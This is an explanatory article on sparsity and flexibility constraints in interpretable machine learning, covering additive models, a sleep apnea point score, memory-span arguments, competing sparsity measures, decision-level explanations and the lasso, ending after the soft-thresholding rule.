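# Sparsity constraints and human-comprehensible models

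## What it means to limit a model's terms, and why people propose it

A predictive model is a formula or procedure that takes known facts about a case and estimates something unknown, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each known fact, such as age or blood pressure, is called a feature. A computer fits the model to records of past cases by adjusting the model's numbers until the estimates roughly match what happened. A fitted model can have anywhere from a handful of these numbers to billions.

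A sparsity constraint limits how many components of a model may be active. A component is a piece that a person can read separately, such as a coefficient, a rule or a curve on a chart. A second constraint limits how complicated each component may be. Statisticians have long used both limits to keep models from fitting noise. Interpretability researchers want them because they are trying to build models that people can understand. They expect that a doctor or an auditor can read, check and correct a model with a few simple components, but will be overwhelmed by one with many.

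### Two limits on one formula

Both limits are easiest to see in a model that adds up one function per feature. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field's open problems, write it this way:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The model has $p$ features, $x_1, \dots, x_p$. Every case starts from the constant $\beta_0$, and each function $f_j$ turns the value of one feature into an amount to add or subtract. $E[y]$ is the average outcome for cases with those feature values. The link function $g$ puts that average on a scale where adding makes sense; for a yes-or-no outcome this is usually the log-odds, because probabilities cannot go above one. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model, or GAM. Since each function depends on only one feature, a person can plot each function on its own chart, and the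 charts together with the constant are the entire model.

Sparsity, in this formula, is a matter of how many of the functions differ from zero. A feature whose function is zero everywhere has no influence on the prediction and needs no chart. Flexibility concerns the shape of the functions that remain. A straight line has one number to learn, its slope. A step function can have many:

$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_k c_{jk}\,\mathbb{1}[x_j > \theta_{jk}]$$

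Each time the feature passes a threshold $\theta_{jk}$, the function jumps by $c_{jk}$. With enough jumps it can approximate nearly any curve, but a person can describe it in one sentence if it has only one or two.

Neither limit implies the other. A model with three features and forty jumps in each and a model with 120 features and one jump in each both have 120 numbers to read, but reading them is quite different. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021), a guide for banks, lists few features and smooth effects as separate items on its checklist, next to additivity, linearity and monotonicity (an effect that only rises or only falls). A smoothness penalty can also flatten real patterns, such as the jump in mortality at around retirement age that Rudin and colleagues point to in one GAM.

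To fit a model under such limits, a modeller solves a problem of the following general form, again from Rudin and colleagues:

$$\text{minimise } \; L(f) + C\,K(f) \quad \text{over every } f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ that satisfies the constraint}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration, and the loss $L(f)$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is, on average, across the past cases. The penalty $K(f)$ grows with whatever makes the model hard to read, such as its number of nonzero terms. A constraint of five features rules out a sixth however much accuracy it would add. A penalty allows a more complex model if it reduces the loss enough, and $C$ sets how much is enough. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) uses the error rate as the loss and the number of nonzero coefficients as the penalty, so $C$ is the most training accuracy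 that the modeller will give up to remove one term. At $C = 0.01$, a term stays only if it corrects about one training case in a hundred.

### A score worked by hand

The smallest useful model of this kind is a scoring system, a linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to build one that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Their data covered 1,922 patients and 33 yes-or-no features. The doctors set three conditions: at most five features, a false positive rate of no more than 20%, and no term that contradicted known medicine. For example, hypertension could not lower a patient's score. An optimisation program then chose which features to include and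 how many points each was worth.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The model predicts sleep apnea if the total is above 1.

A 64-year-old man with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 gets 4 points for age, 4 for hypertension and 2 for body mass index. His total of 10 is well above the threshold, so the model predicts apnea. A woman of the same age and body mass index, without hypertension, gets 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, and the model predicts no apnea. If she later develops hypertension, her total rises to 4 and the model predicts apnea.

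The two rows on body mass index together form a step function, worth 0 points below 30, 2 points from 30 up to 40, and 4 points from 40. The score therefore has five components if one counts rows and four if one counts functions of a feature. Ustun and Rudin counted rows when they capped the score at five features.

A point score has to be accurate as well as easy to add up. On patients held out from the fitting, the score correctly flagged 61.4% of those with apnea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it.

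### What people hope to gain

Much of the case for small models rests on simulatability. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model simulatable if its intended user can work through in their head how it gets from any input to its output. They consider this a very strict requirement, which a model can generally meet only if it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Their example is a list of seven if-then statements, learned from the records of 12,586 people, that estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat.

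Anyone can add the apnea score's five small numbers, but knowing what the model does across all patients is harder. The doctors who worked with Ustun and Rudin tried the score on typical cases and then put it into words. Their rule predicts apnea for a man if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has an index of at least 30. It predicts apnea for a woman if her index is at least 40 and she either is 60 or over or has hypertension. The rule is correct for men but wrong for some women. A woman of 60 or over with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 whatever she weighs, which is a positive result, but the verbal rule predicts no apnea unless her index is at least 40. The woman in the worked example becomes such a case once she develops hypertension. The correct rule predicts apnea for a woman who meets any two of the three conditions.

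Specialists made this mistake when describing a model with five rows, which should lower confidence that having few components guarantees understanding. But a reader can find the mistake by hand in a couple of minutes, and could not do so with a model of several hundred terms.

A small model also needs less data. Rudin and colleagues compare a model that has five hand-typed inputs with one that has 130, roughly the number that COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending in US courts, may require. If, for illustration, a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, a form with five entries will contain at least one error about 5% of the time, and a form with 130 entries about 73% of the time. The short form is also quicker to proofread. But each error in a sparse model tends to do more damage. One wrong entry among 130 will often change the result only a little, whereas a wrong tick for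 hypertension changes the apnea score by 4 points, enough to reverse the prediction for many patients.

People can also use the model to answer "what if" questions. Suppose the woman with hypertension asks whether losing weight would bring her score back under the threshold. It would not, because dropping below a body mass index of 30 removes 2 points and leaves her at 2. Rudin and colleagues remark that this sort of reasoning gets much harder if the points are 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. They are surely right, but that model has as many terms as the original, so the convenience comes from the round numbers. Sparsity contributes a short list of things to vary. The answer concerns only the model's output, and not what would happen to the woman's breathing if she lost weight. As Murdoch and colleagues stress, models of this kind usually describe associations in data and not causes.

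Finally, Rudin and colleagues call sparsity necessary wherever practitioners must memorise the model, as a doctor may have to when there is no screen at the bedside. CHADS2, a score for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for a previous stroke. Its name is made from the initials of these factors, so a doctor who remembers the name can recall most of the model.

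These reasons can call for limiting different things. A clerk's errors depend on how many facts the clerk must type in, while a doctor who memorises a score must also learn every threshold and point value. A modeller who caps the number of terms without asking which of these matters could easily limit the wrong thing.

### What the memory experiments measured

Several of these reasons rest on a claim from psychology that people can handle only seven things at once, plus or minus two. Ustun and Rudin made this claim in 2014 and again in 2015, and Rudin and colleagues repeat it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, mention a program for learning chess endgames whose designers capped the number of clauses in each definition for the same reason. The number comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), one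 of the best-known papers in psychology.

Miller reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a single tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They rarely made mistakes with four tones but often did with five or more. They could reliably sort pitch into about six classes, loudness into about five, and saltiness into about four. In the other kind, an experimenter read a list aloud, one item per second, and the listener repeated it back. People managed about nine binary digits, or about five one-syllable English words. Miller argued that these are separate limits that happen to fall near the same number, and closed by suspecting that all the sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

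The limit on recall applies to the number of chunks, not the amount of information they contain. A chunk is any unit the person has already learned to treat as one thing. Miller described how Sidney Smith, a psychologist, drilled himself to rename groups of binary digits and could then repeat about 40 digits. The acronym CHADS2 similarly groups the risk factors in a stroke score into one chunk.

Later estimates are lower. The psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of working memory at about four chunks. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, this estimate holds when experimenters minimise help from long-term memory and grouping. In experiments by Chen and Cowan that *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews, people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list. Memory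 span also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of between four and five for colours but only one or two for shaded cubes. If a cap on model size did follow from memory span, it would be unclear whether the cap should be seven, four or two.

A more basic difficulty is that Miller's listeners could not look back at the list, while a doctor with the apnea score on a card can. She only has to keep the running total and her current row in mind, even if the card has thirty rows. Thirty rows would take longer and give her more chances to make a mistake, but neither problem has anything to do with a memory span of seven.

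Miller himself said much the same. In 1998 Mark Halpern, an editor of technical manuals, asked him about a manager's rule that no list in the company's documentation should exceed seven items, or nine at most. Miller replied that neither of his limits bears on "a person's capacity to comprehend printed text" (reproduced in Tufte, 2003, *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*).

The memory argument is more convincing in a weaker form. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, concerns learning and problem-solving rather than recall. It holds that a task gets hard when a person must keep many elements in mind at once because each affects how to treat the others. Putting the score into words for all patients is hard in this way, since one has to consider how sex, age, weight and hypertension combine, whereas reading off one patient's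 score is not. The sleep doctors had trouble putting the score into words.

Two inferences seem to follow, though no experiment described so far tests them. An additive model should be able to have more components than a model full of interactions and still be understood, because a reader can take its charts one at a time. Limiting flexibility may also matter as much as limiting the number of components, since "risk rises steadily with age" is plausibly one chunk and a curve with a dozen bends is not. None of this gives a specific limit. The cap of five in the apnea score came from doctors who wanted to be able to explain the model to colleagues quickly, which is a good reason that doesn't depend on Miller's findings.

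The number of components may not be the right measure of how much mental effort a model takes to follow. Ai and colleagues argue that whether a learned rule helps a person depends on both its length and the work needed to carry it out. A short rule that someone must apply repeatedly to its own results can take more effort than a long rule applied once.

### The complaint that a model is too simple

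Some critics think small models can put people off. Rudin and colleagues quote a line they attribute to Elomaa (1994) and Freitas (2014): "Humans by nature are mentally opposed to too simplistic representations of complex relations." Ustun and Rudin had already conceded in 2014 that a model can be so sparse that people think it oversimplifies, and that a model one audience finds clear may be opaque to another.

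This is too sweeping as a claim about all humans, but the suspicion can be reasonable in particular cases. Snoring, for example, is a well-known risk factor for sleep apnea and was among the features available to the program, yet it does not appear in the score. A sleep specialist who notices this might reasonably hesitate. The model may have discarded something useful, or the omission may be harmless because other rows already carry most of the same information. She can't tell which from the score alone.

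In answer to the objection, Rudin and colleagues write that sparsity is often one part of interpretability, but that model builders would not equate the two. For loan decisions, they suggest using a larger model to combine several small ones, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default. For photographs, they drop sparsity in the inputs altogether, since using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier clear to anyone. They also deny that interpretable models are meant to win trust. Such models let a person decide whether to trust them, and that person may well decide not to.

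The reply is sensible, but if sparsity is only one ingredient of interpretability, evidence that interpretable models do well is not yet evidence for making them sparse. Rudin and colleagues hold that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for very small models. The case for sparsity therefore needs evidence of what sparsity itself contributes.

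### Three claims that need separate evidence

Advocates of sparse models tend to assert three things together, and each of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that sparse models are easier to simulate, meaning that people given the model and a case will correctly work out its prediction more often or faster than they would with a dense model of the same kind. This claim is the easiest to test because researchers can compare people's answers with the model's actual prediction.

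Another is that they are easier to audit, so people will more often notice when the model is wrong or unfair, or has learned something foolish from its data. Being able to simulate a model doesn't guarantee this, since a nurse can add up the apnea points flawlessly for years without asking whether the points are any good. Auditing can also succeed without much sparsity. Murdoch and colleagues describe how researchers examined a model of death from pneumonia and found that it treated asthma as protective. In the hospital records, patients with asthma had died less often because they had received aggressive care, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away people in danger. That model used 46 features and included pairwise terms as well as single curves. The researchers caught the error because they could inspect each piece separately, so the additive form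 helped at least as much as any limit on the number of terms.

The last claim is that explanations of sparse models are more reliable, which means both faithful and stable. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. A scoring system has an obvious advantage here because the table of points is the model, though the doctors' verbal rule shows how quickly that advantage can disappear when someone paraphrases the table. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the data change slightly, and sparsity does not guarantee this. Murdoch and colleagues warn that if small changes to the data alter which terms the model keeps, nobody should interpret the coefficients. Two hospitals with slightly different records could run the same program and get different five-row tables. Both tables would be easy to add up, but the doctors at each hospital would come away with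 a different idea of which risk factors matter.

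## How sparsity and flexibility are measured

To find out whether sparser models are easier to audit, researchers first need a way to tell which of two models is sparser. They have many measures for this, and the measures often disagree. Two invented credit models make the disagreements easy to see. Suppose a lender knows twelve facts about every applicant and rescales each one to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more risk. The lender's linear model adds up all twelve:

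$$s_{\text{linear}} = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{12}$$

The lender's step model is a GAM that uses only three of the facts. Each of its three curves has 20 evenly spaced steps and rises by 0.2 at every step:

$$s_{\text{step}} = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.2\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[x_j > \tfrac{k}{21}\right]$$

Both scores run from 0 to 12, and under either model the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6.

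### Counting components

The simplest measure is the number of features a model uses, which is 12 for the linear model and 3 for the step model. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a survey of ways to tune models towards several goals at once, call it a popular and often suitable proxy for complexity. If some features cost more to collect than others, a modeller can minimise a weighted count instead:

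$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the model uses feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the cost of that feature. A blood test would then count for more than a patient's age.

The L0 count is the number of coefficients that differ from zero:

$$\lVert c\rVert_0 = \#\{j : c_j \neq 0\}$$

L0 is again 12 for the linear model, which has one coefficient per feature, but 60 for the step model, which has one per jump. Which model is sparser therefore depends on which of the two most basic counts is used.

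Measures of sparsity can also give different values for a single linear model when some of its features are categorical, such as the purpose of a loan. Slides for *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) show a linear credit model with 56 terms. It has 20 features, but each category has its own coefficient, and the purpose of the loan accounts for nine of them. Four of the 56 coefficients round to zero. The model could fairly be described as having 20, 52 or 56 components, and merging a few rare loan purposes would change two of those numbers without making much difference to a reader. Comparing term counts therefore means little unless both models code their categories in the same way.

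Other types of model have their own measures of size. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and people measure its size by its depth (the most questions needed to reach a prediction) or its number of leaves (the endpoints, where the tree gives a prediction). They measure a set of if-then rules by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes that researchers often treat such sizes as measures of interpretability.

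These counts depend on how the model is written. A tree with eight leaves and three questions on the path to each leaf contains seven questions. Rewritten as eight rules, one per leaf, it makes the same predictions but has 24 conditions. Counts also aren't comparable across model families. A person can read the step model from three charts, but a tree that reproduced its scores exactly would need a leaf for every combination of levels, which is 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 leaves.

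Another problem is that when features are correlated, models with different feature counts can give the same scores. If rent is always a third of income in the lender's records, a model that uses both could give every past applicant the same score as a model that uses only income. A low count can also make a model seem fairer than it is. If the lender deletes sex from the data but keeps occupation and working hours, the count drops by one, but the model may still treat men and women differently because the remaining features contain much of the same information.

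### When coefficients are small but not zero

L0 makes no distinction between a coefficient of 5 and one of 0.0001. One remedy is to count only coefficients larger than some threshold, but the answer then depends on the threshold. Another is to add up the sizes, which gives the L1 measure:

$$\lVert c\rVert_1 = \sum_j |c_j|$$

The two credit models have the same L1 norm, since 12 × 1 and 60 × 0.2 both equal 12. The L1 norm also depends on units. A coefficient for income in thousands of dollars is a thousand times larger than the one for the same income in dollars, so modellers usually put features on a common scale first.

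Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, looked for something better than either. They worked in signal processing, where a sparse signal is one in which a few coefficients hold most of the energy, and they noticed that economists had long studied the same property under the name of inequality. A list of coefficients is sparse in the way that a country is unequal, with a few entries owning nearly everything. Two of the measures they examined are kurtosis, which is large when a few entries dominate, and the Gini index, which economists use for wealth:

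$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_j c_j^4}{\left(\sum_j c_j^2\right)^2} \qquad\qquad G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c\rVert_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}\right)$$

For the Gini index one ignores signs and sorts the $N$ entries from smallest to largest, so that $c_{(1)}$ is the smallest. It is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when one entry of a long list holds everything. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of them from economics. The results for the measures discussed here were:

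| Criterion | L0 | L1 | Kurtosis | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking from a large entry to enlarge a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | no | yes |
| Multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeating the whole list changes nothing | no | no | no | yes |
| Making one entry enormous raises sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
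| Adding a zero to the list raises sparsity | yes | no | no | yes |

The list 0, 1, 3, 5 shows why the first criterion is attractive. Moving one unit from the largest entry to the second-smallest gives 0, 2, 3, 4, which is more even. L0 stays at three nonzero entries and L1 at 9, but the Gini index falls from 0.47 to 0.36.

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it. It is a good measure of how concentrated a model's coefficients are, but a poor measure of how much there is to read, because two of the criteria suit human readers badly. One requires the index to stay the same when the list of coefficients is repeated, although the reader then has twice as many to read. Hurley and Rickard concede that this criterion is arguable for some applications. The other requires the index to rise when zeros are added, although a reader never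 sees them. For example, the linear credit model has a Gini index of 0 if the lender's database holds only the model's twelve features and 0.99 if it holds 1,200, even though the written formula is the same.

Which model counts as sparser also depends on what goes into the list. If each entry is the total rise of one feature's function, the linear model's list has twelve ones, and the step model's has three fours and nine zeros. Kurtosis is then 0.08 for the linear model and 0.33 for the step model, so the step model is sparser. If the entries are the fitted coefficients, kurtosis is 0.08 for the linear model and 0.02 for the step model, so the linear model is sparser.

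### How complicated a single curve is

The obvious measure of a curve's flexibility is its number of steps or, for a smooth curve made of several pieces, its number of knots, the points where the pieces join. Each curve in the step model has 20 steps. This count does not reflect the size or direction of the steps. A curve with 20 equal upward steps looks almost like a straight line, while one whose 20 steps alternate between up and down is hard to describe.

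Statisticians often prefer effective degrees of freedom. Many fitting methods produce their fitted values $\hat y$ by multiplying the recorded outcomes $y$ by a matrix $H$, and the measure is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries:

$$\hat y = Hy \qquad\qquad \text{edf} = \operatorname{tr}(H) = \sum_i H_{ii}$$

Each $H_{ii}$ is how much the fitted value for case $i$ changes when the recorded outcome for that case increases by one. A very flexible curve follows each recorded outcome closely, so its entries are large. Without a penalty, the sum of the entries is the number of coefficients. For example, a polynomial of degree $p$ has $p+1$ effective degrees of freedom, as *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) notes. A smoothness penalty reduces the sum, which need not be a whole number. In *Orthogonalized smoothing for rescaled spike and slab models* (2008), the curves for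 men and women had 4.2 and 5.8 effective degrees of freedom, although each had 25 polynomial terms available. *Just Another Gibbs Additive Modeller* (2016) shows how to divide the total among the curves of a GAM.

If the lender fitted both credit models without a penalty, the linear model has 12 effective degrees of freedom and the step model has 60, not counting the constant. A strong penalty on differences between neighbouring jumps could bring the step model close to 3. Its charts might look identical with and without the penalty, because effective degrees of freedom measure how much freedom the fitting method had. That freedom matters a great deal for overfitting, but a reader can't see it in the fitted curve.

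Roughness describes the curve itself. It adds up how sharply the slope changes along the way:

$$J(f) = \int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

A straight line has a roughness of 0. A step function has no second derivative at its jumps, so the natural substitute is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring jumps, $\sum_k (c_{k+1}-c_k)^2$. The step model's curves have equal jumps, so their roughness is also 0. If every second step went down instead of up, L0 and L1 would stay the same, but each curve would have a roughness of 19 × 0.4² = 3.04. Roughness is an imperfect measure too, because it penalises a single clean jump that is easy to describe in a sentence.

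### Measures that apply to any model

All the measures so far require access to a model's coefficients or leaves. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three that need only its predictions, so one can compare a neural network with a GAM. They start from the fact that one can write any prediction function as a constant, plus a curve for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features, and so on:

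$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

The same function can be split like this in many ways, so they choose one. To draw the curve for a feature, they take the cases whose value for that feature lies in a narrow interval, move that value from one end of the interval to the other, and average the change in the prediction. Adding up these average changes from one interval to the next gives the curve, which statisticians call an accumulated local effect.

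The number of features a model uses is estimated by sampling some cases, replacing one feature's value with a value from another case, and checking whether any prediction changes. If one does, the model uses that feature. In a test on decision trees for house prices, the estimate was off by 0.02 features on average with 50 sampled cases, and exact with 500.

Interaction strength is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the single-feature curves cannot explain. Writing $f_{\text{main}}$ for the constant plus all the single-feature curves,

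$$\text{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x^{(i)}) - f_{\text{main}}(x^{(i)})\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x^{(i)}) - f_0\right)^2}$$

A value of 0 means that a reader can learn everything about the model from the charts of its single features. Both credit models score 0 because they only add points. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted the age of abalone scored 0.30. The value depends on which output one examines. The credit models are additive in points, but the decision to refuse is not, since an extra point makes no difference to an applicant who is far from the threshold. The same is true of the sleep apnea score, and the doctors who misdescribed it were trying to describe its decisions, not its points.

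Main effect complexity asks how many numbers one needs to describe a curve using straight segments. For feature $j$ it is

$$\text{MEC}_j = K + (\text{number of segments that are not flat}) - 1$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of segments that captures the curve well enough, which Molnar and colleagues set at 95% of its variation. The score for the whole model is an average over features that gives more weight to curves with larger effects. A straight line scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Describing one of the step model's curves exactly takes 21 flat segments, which would give 20. But if applicants are spread evenly, a single straight line captures 99.8% of the curve's variation, so the step model also scores 1. That seems right for someone who wants to know how risk changes with income, and wrong for someone who has to look up the points by hand. If the steps alternated between up and down, no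 short description would do and the score would be about 20.

As with the invented models, one real model can use fewer features while another has simpler effects. Molnar and colleagues predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features. A penalised linear model used 50 features and had a main effect complexity of 1.0, while a GAM used 14 features and had a complexity of 1.7. Neither had any interactions, and their errors were similar (351 and 360), so the choice depends on whether the reader would rather interpret 50 coefficients or 14 curves.

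The measures sometimes rate a small, readable model as more complex than a much larger one. On the abalone data, a tree of depth two that used one feature had a main effect complexity of 3.0, against 1.7 for the random forest. The tree has at most four leaves and is easy to read, but its predictions jump abruptly, while the forest smooths out such jumps by averaging many trees. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure in this way. They also point out that the interaction measure does not separate interactions between two features from those among more, and that a seasonal curve needs many straight segments even though people find it easy to describe.

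Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, count different things. They use the share of available features that the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is non-monotone, meaning that it sometimes rises and sometimes falls:

$$\text{NNM} = \frac{\#\{j : \text{the effect of } x_j \text{ is non-monotone}\}}{p}$$

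Lenders often require monotone effects, because it is hard to defend a model in which an extra missed payment improves someone's score. Testing a finished model can miss a dip, so Schneider and colleagues rely on the constraints they imposed when fitting it. Both credit models score 0 for non-monotonicity. If the step model's steps alternated up and down, all three of its features would be non-monotone, and it would score 3 out of 12, or 0.25.

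Both groups search for models that no other model beats on every measure at once, and leave the choice among them to the user rather than combining the measures into one score. For a dataset of 4,870 white wines, Molnar and colleagues found 27 such models.

### Sparsity of a single decision

An applicant who has just been refused a loan does not need to read the whole model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, argue that for this person the relevant question is how few features it takes to explain the refusal. Their Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV, compares the applicant with a reference, which is a typical person who received the opposite decision. One replaces the applicant's values with the reference's values, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. The smallest number of replacements that works is called SEV⁻:

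$$\text{SEV}^- = \min_{b\in\{0,1\}^p} \lVert 1-b\rVert_0 \quad\text{such that}\quad f\big(b\odot x + (1-b)\odot r\big) = 0$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $r$ is the reference, and $f$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. The applicant keeps their own value for entry $j$ when $b_j$ is 1 and takes the reference's value when it is 0. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A computer tries all single replacements, then all pairs, and so on.

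The slides by Sun, Wang and Rudin apply this to the credit model with 56 terms. An applicant named Arun asked for more than $10,000 and was refused. The model has 20 features, but Arun's SEV⁻ is 1 because replacing the loan amount alone reverses the refusal.

SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts how many of the applicant's values it takes to produce a refusal. It can differ from SEV⁻. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high school education. The reference has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a degree. Giving the reference the applicant's loan amount is enough for a refusal, so SEV⁺ is 1. Getting the applicant approved takes two changes, for example to housing and loan amount, so SEV⁻ is 2.

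Low values are common. On a German credit dataset, a neural network and a set of boosted trees used up to all 20 features, but SEV⁻ averaged 1.58 for both. Exceptions include boosted trees on a home-equity loan dataset, where the average was about 4. Sun and colleagues also trained models specifically to lower the measure. On census income data, a linear model with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, while one trained this way had no zero coefficients and averaged 1.00, the lowest possible value.

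This shows that short explanations of decisions don't require a sparse model. But a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because one way to lower SEV⁺ for linear models is to put the typical accepted person right at the edge of refusal, where almost any change would get them refused. The formula that Sun and colleagues minimise rewards this.

The choice of reference matters just as much. The original version used the average member of the opposite class. *Improving Decision Sparsity*, the 2024 extension, gives the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history, whom such a reference might tell that 15 years would have changed the decision. That is true of the model and useless to the applicant, who would have had to start borrowing at six. The extension offers three alternatives:

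- Group the accepted people into clusters, and compare each applicant with the centre of the nearest one. A domain expert can check the short list of centres in advance.
- Let the reference shift slightly if that shortens the explanation.
- For a decision tree, treat every accepting leaf as a possible reference, and choose the one that requires the fewest changes.

If an explanation still describes an unusual person, the method can keep replacing values until it describes a more typical one, but this makes the explanation longer. Typicality and brevity conflict because distant references tend to give shorter explanations. For one home-loan applicant, the explanation used 3 features with the average reference, 3 with clusters, 2 with a shifted reference and 1 with a tree. Trees have a built-in advantage because changing the answer to one question is always enough when a refusal leaf is next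 to an acceptance leaf, even if the tree has hundreds of other leaves.

SEV is also a poor guide for auditors. Sun and colleagues let a lender exclude features that applicants can't change, such as age, but they warn that this may hide a model's biases. When they excluded age and sex from explanations of a model of reoffending, 34% of its predictions had no explanation left. Even a faithful explanation of one decision omits features that affected only other people's decisions. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024), which explains image classifiers through visual concepts, distinguishes between checking one prediction and checking the whole model. It uses "sparsity" for the share of concepts that are close to zero in one image's explanation, and "parsimony" for having few concepts in total. If each image involves three concepts out of a thousand, a person needs to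 understand only three to check one image but all thousand to check the model.

### The two credit models side by side

The SEV rows below use a reference with a value of 0.25 on every fact. Applicant A has 0.75 on all twelve facts. Applicant B has 0.75 on seven facts, including the three in the step model, and 0.25 on the other five.

| Measure | Linear model | Step model | Sparser or simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
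| Features used | 12 | 3 | Step |
| Nonzero coefficients (L0) | 12 | 60 | Linear |
| Total size of coefficients (L1) | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Gini index across the twelve features | 0 | 0.75 | Step |
| Kurtosis of the fitted coefficients | 0.08 | 0.02 | Linear |
| Effective degrees of freedom, no penalty | 12 | 60 | Linear |
| Roughness | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Interaction strength | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | 1 | Tie |
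| Non-monotone features | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| SEV⁻ for applicant A | 6 | 2 | Step |
| SEV⁻ for applicant B | 1 | 2 | Linear |

Applicant A scores 9 under both models. Each replacement removes half a point in the linear model and 2 points in the step model. Reaching a score of 6 or below therefore takes six replacements in the linear model and two in the step model. Applicant B also scores 9 in the step model but 6.5 in the linear model, where one replacement is enough. If the steps alternated, the linear model would do better on roughness, main effect complexity and monotonicity, where the two models now tie.

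A researcher could therefore call either model the sparser one without miscounting. The sensible choice depends on the job. The step model suits a clerk who types in the data, and the linear model suits someone who has to memorise the points. An auditor who looks at charts probably cares most about the number of charts and the shape of the curves.

Even a well-chosen measure is only a proxy for what people understand. Schneider and colleagues warn that a model can do well on all three of their measures and still be complex. Karl and colleagues call interpretability and complexity highly subjective terms. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks families of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions, rather than by counting parts. It ranks a generalisation of decision trees as more interpretable than neural networks,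 as most people would expect, but what is hard for a computer need not be hard for a person. The same doubt applies to more specialised measures, such as the number of visual chunks in a chart, the Clarity metric for image classifiers or the size of a circuit in a language model.

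## How sparse models are fitted

Once a modeller has decided which components to count, a computer must find the most accurate model with a low count. It can minimise an easier substitute for the count, which is fast, or search for the best small model directly, which may take hours. The choice of method affects how good the resulting model is, so if a five-term score predicts badly, the limit of five may be too strict, or the method may have missed a better five-term score.

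### How an L1 penalty removes terms

The usual shortcut is the lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients (L1) instead of their number (L0). Suppose that three features are uncorrelated and share a common scale, and that ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, gives them coefficients of 5, 2 and 0.6. Because the features are uncorrelated, the lasso can deal with each coefficient separately. If $b$ is the least-squares value, the lasso chooses the $\beta$ that minimises

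$$\tfrac12(b-\beta)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$$

The first part is the fit lost by moving away from $b$, and $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of size. Set $\lambda$ to 1 and start every coefficient at zero. Raising a coefficient by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ improves the fit by about $b\varepsilon$ and costs $\varepsilon$. For the third feature the gain is only $0.6\varepsilon$, so its coefficient stays at zero. The first coefficient is well worth raising, but the gain falls as it approaches 5. At 4 the next tiny step gains exactly what it costs, so the coefficient stops there, and by the same reasoning the second stops at 1. The general rule, known as soft thresholding, is

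$$\hat\beta = \operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b|-\lambda,\,0)$$

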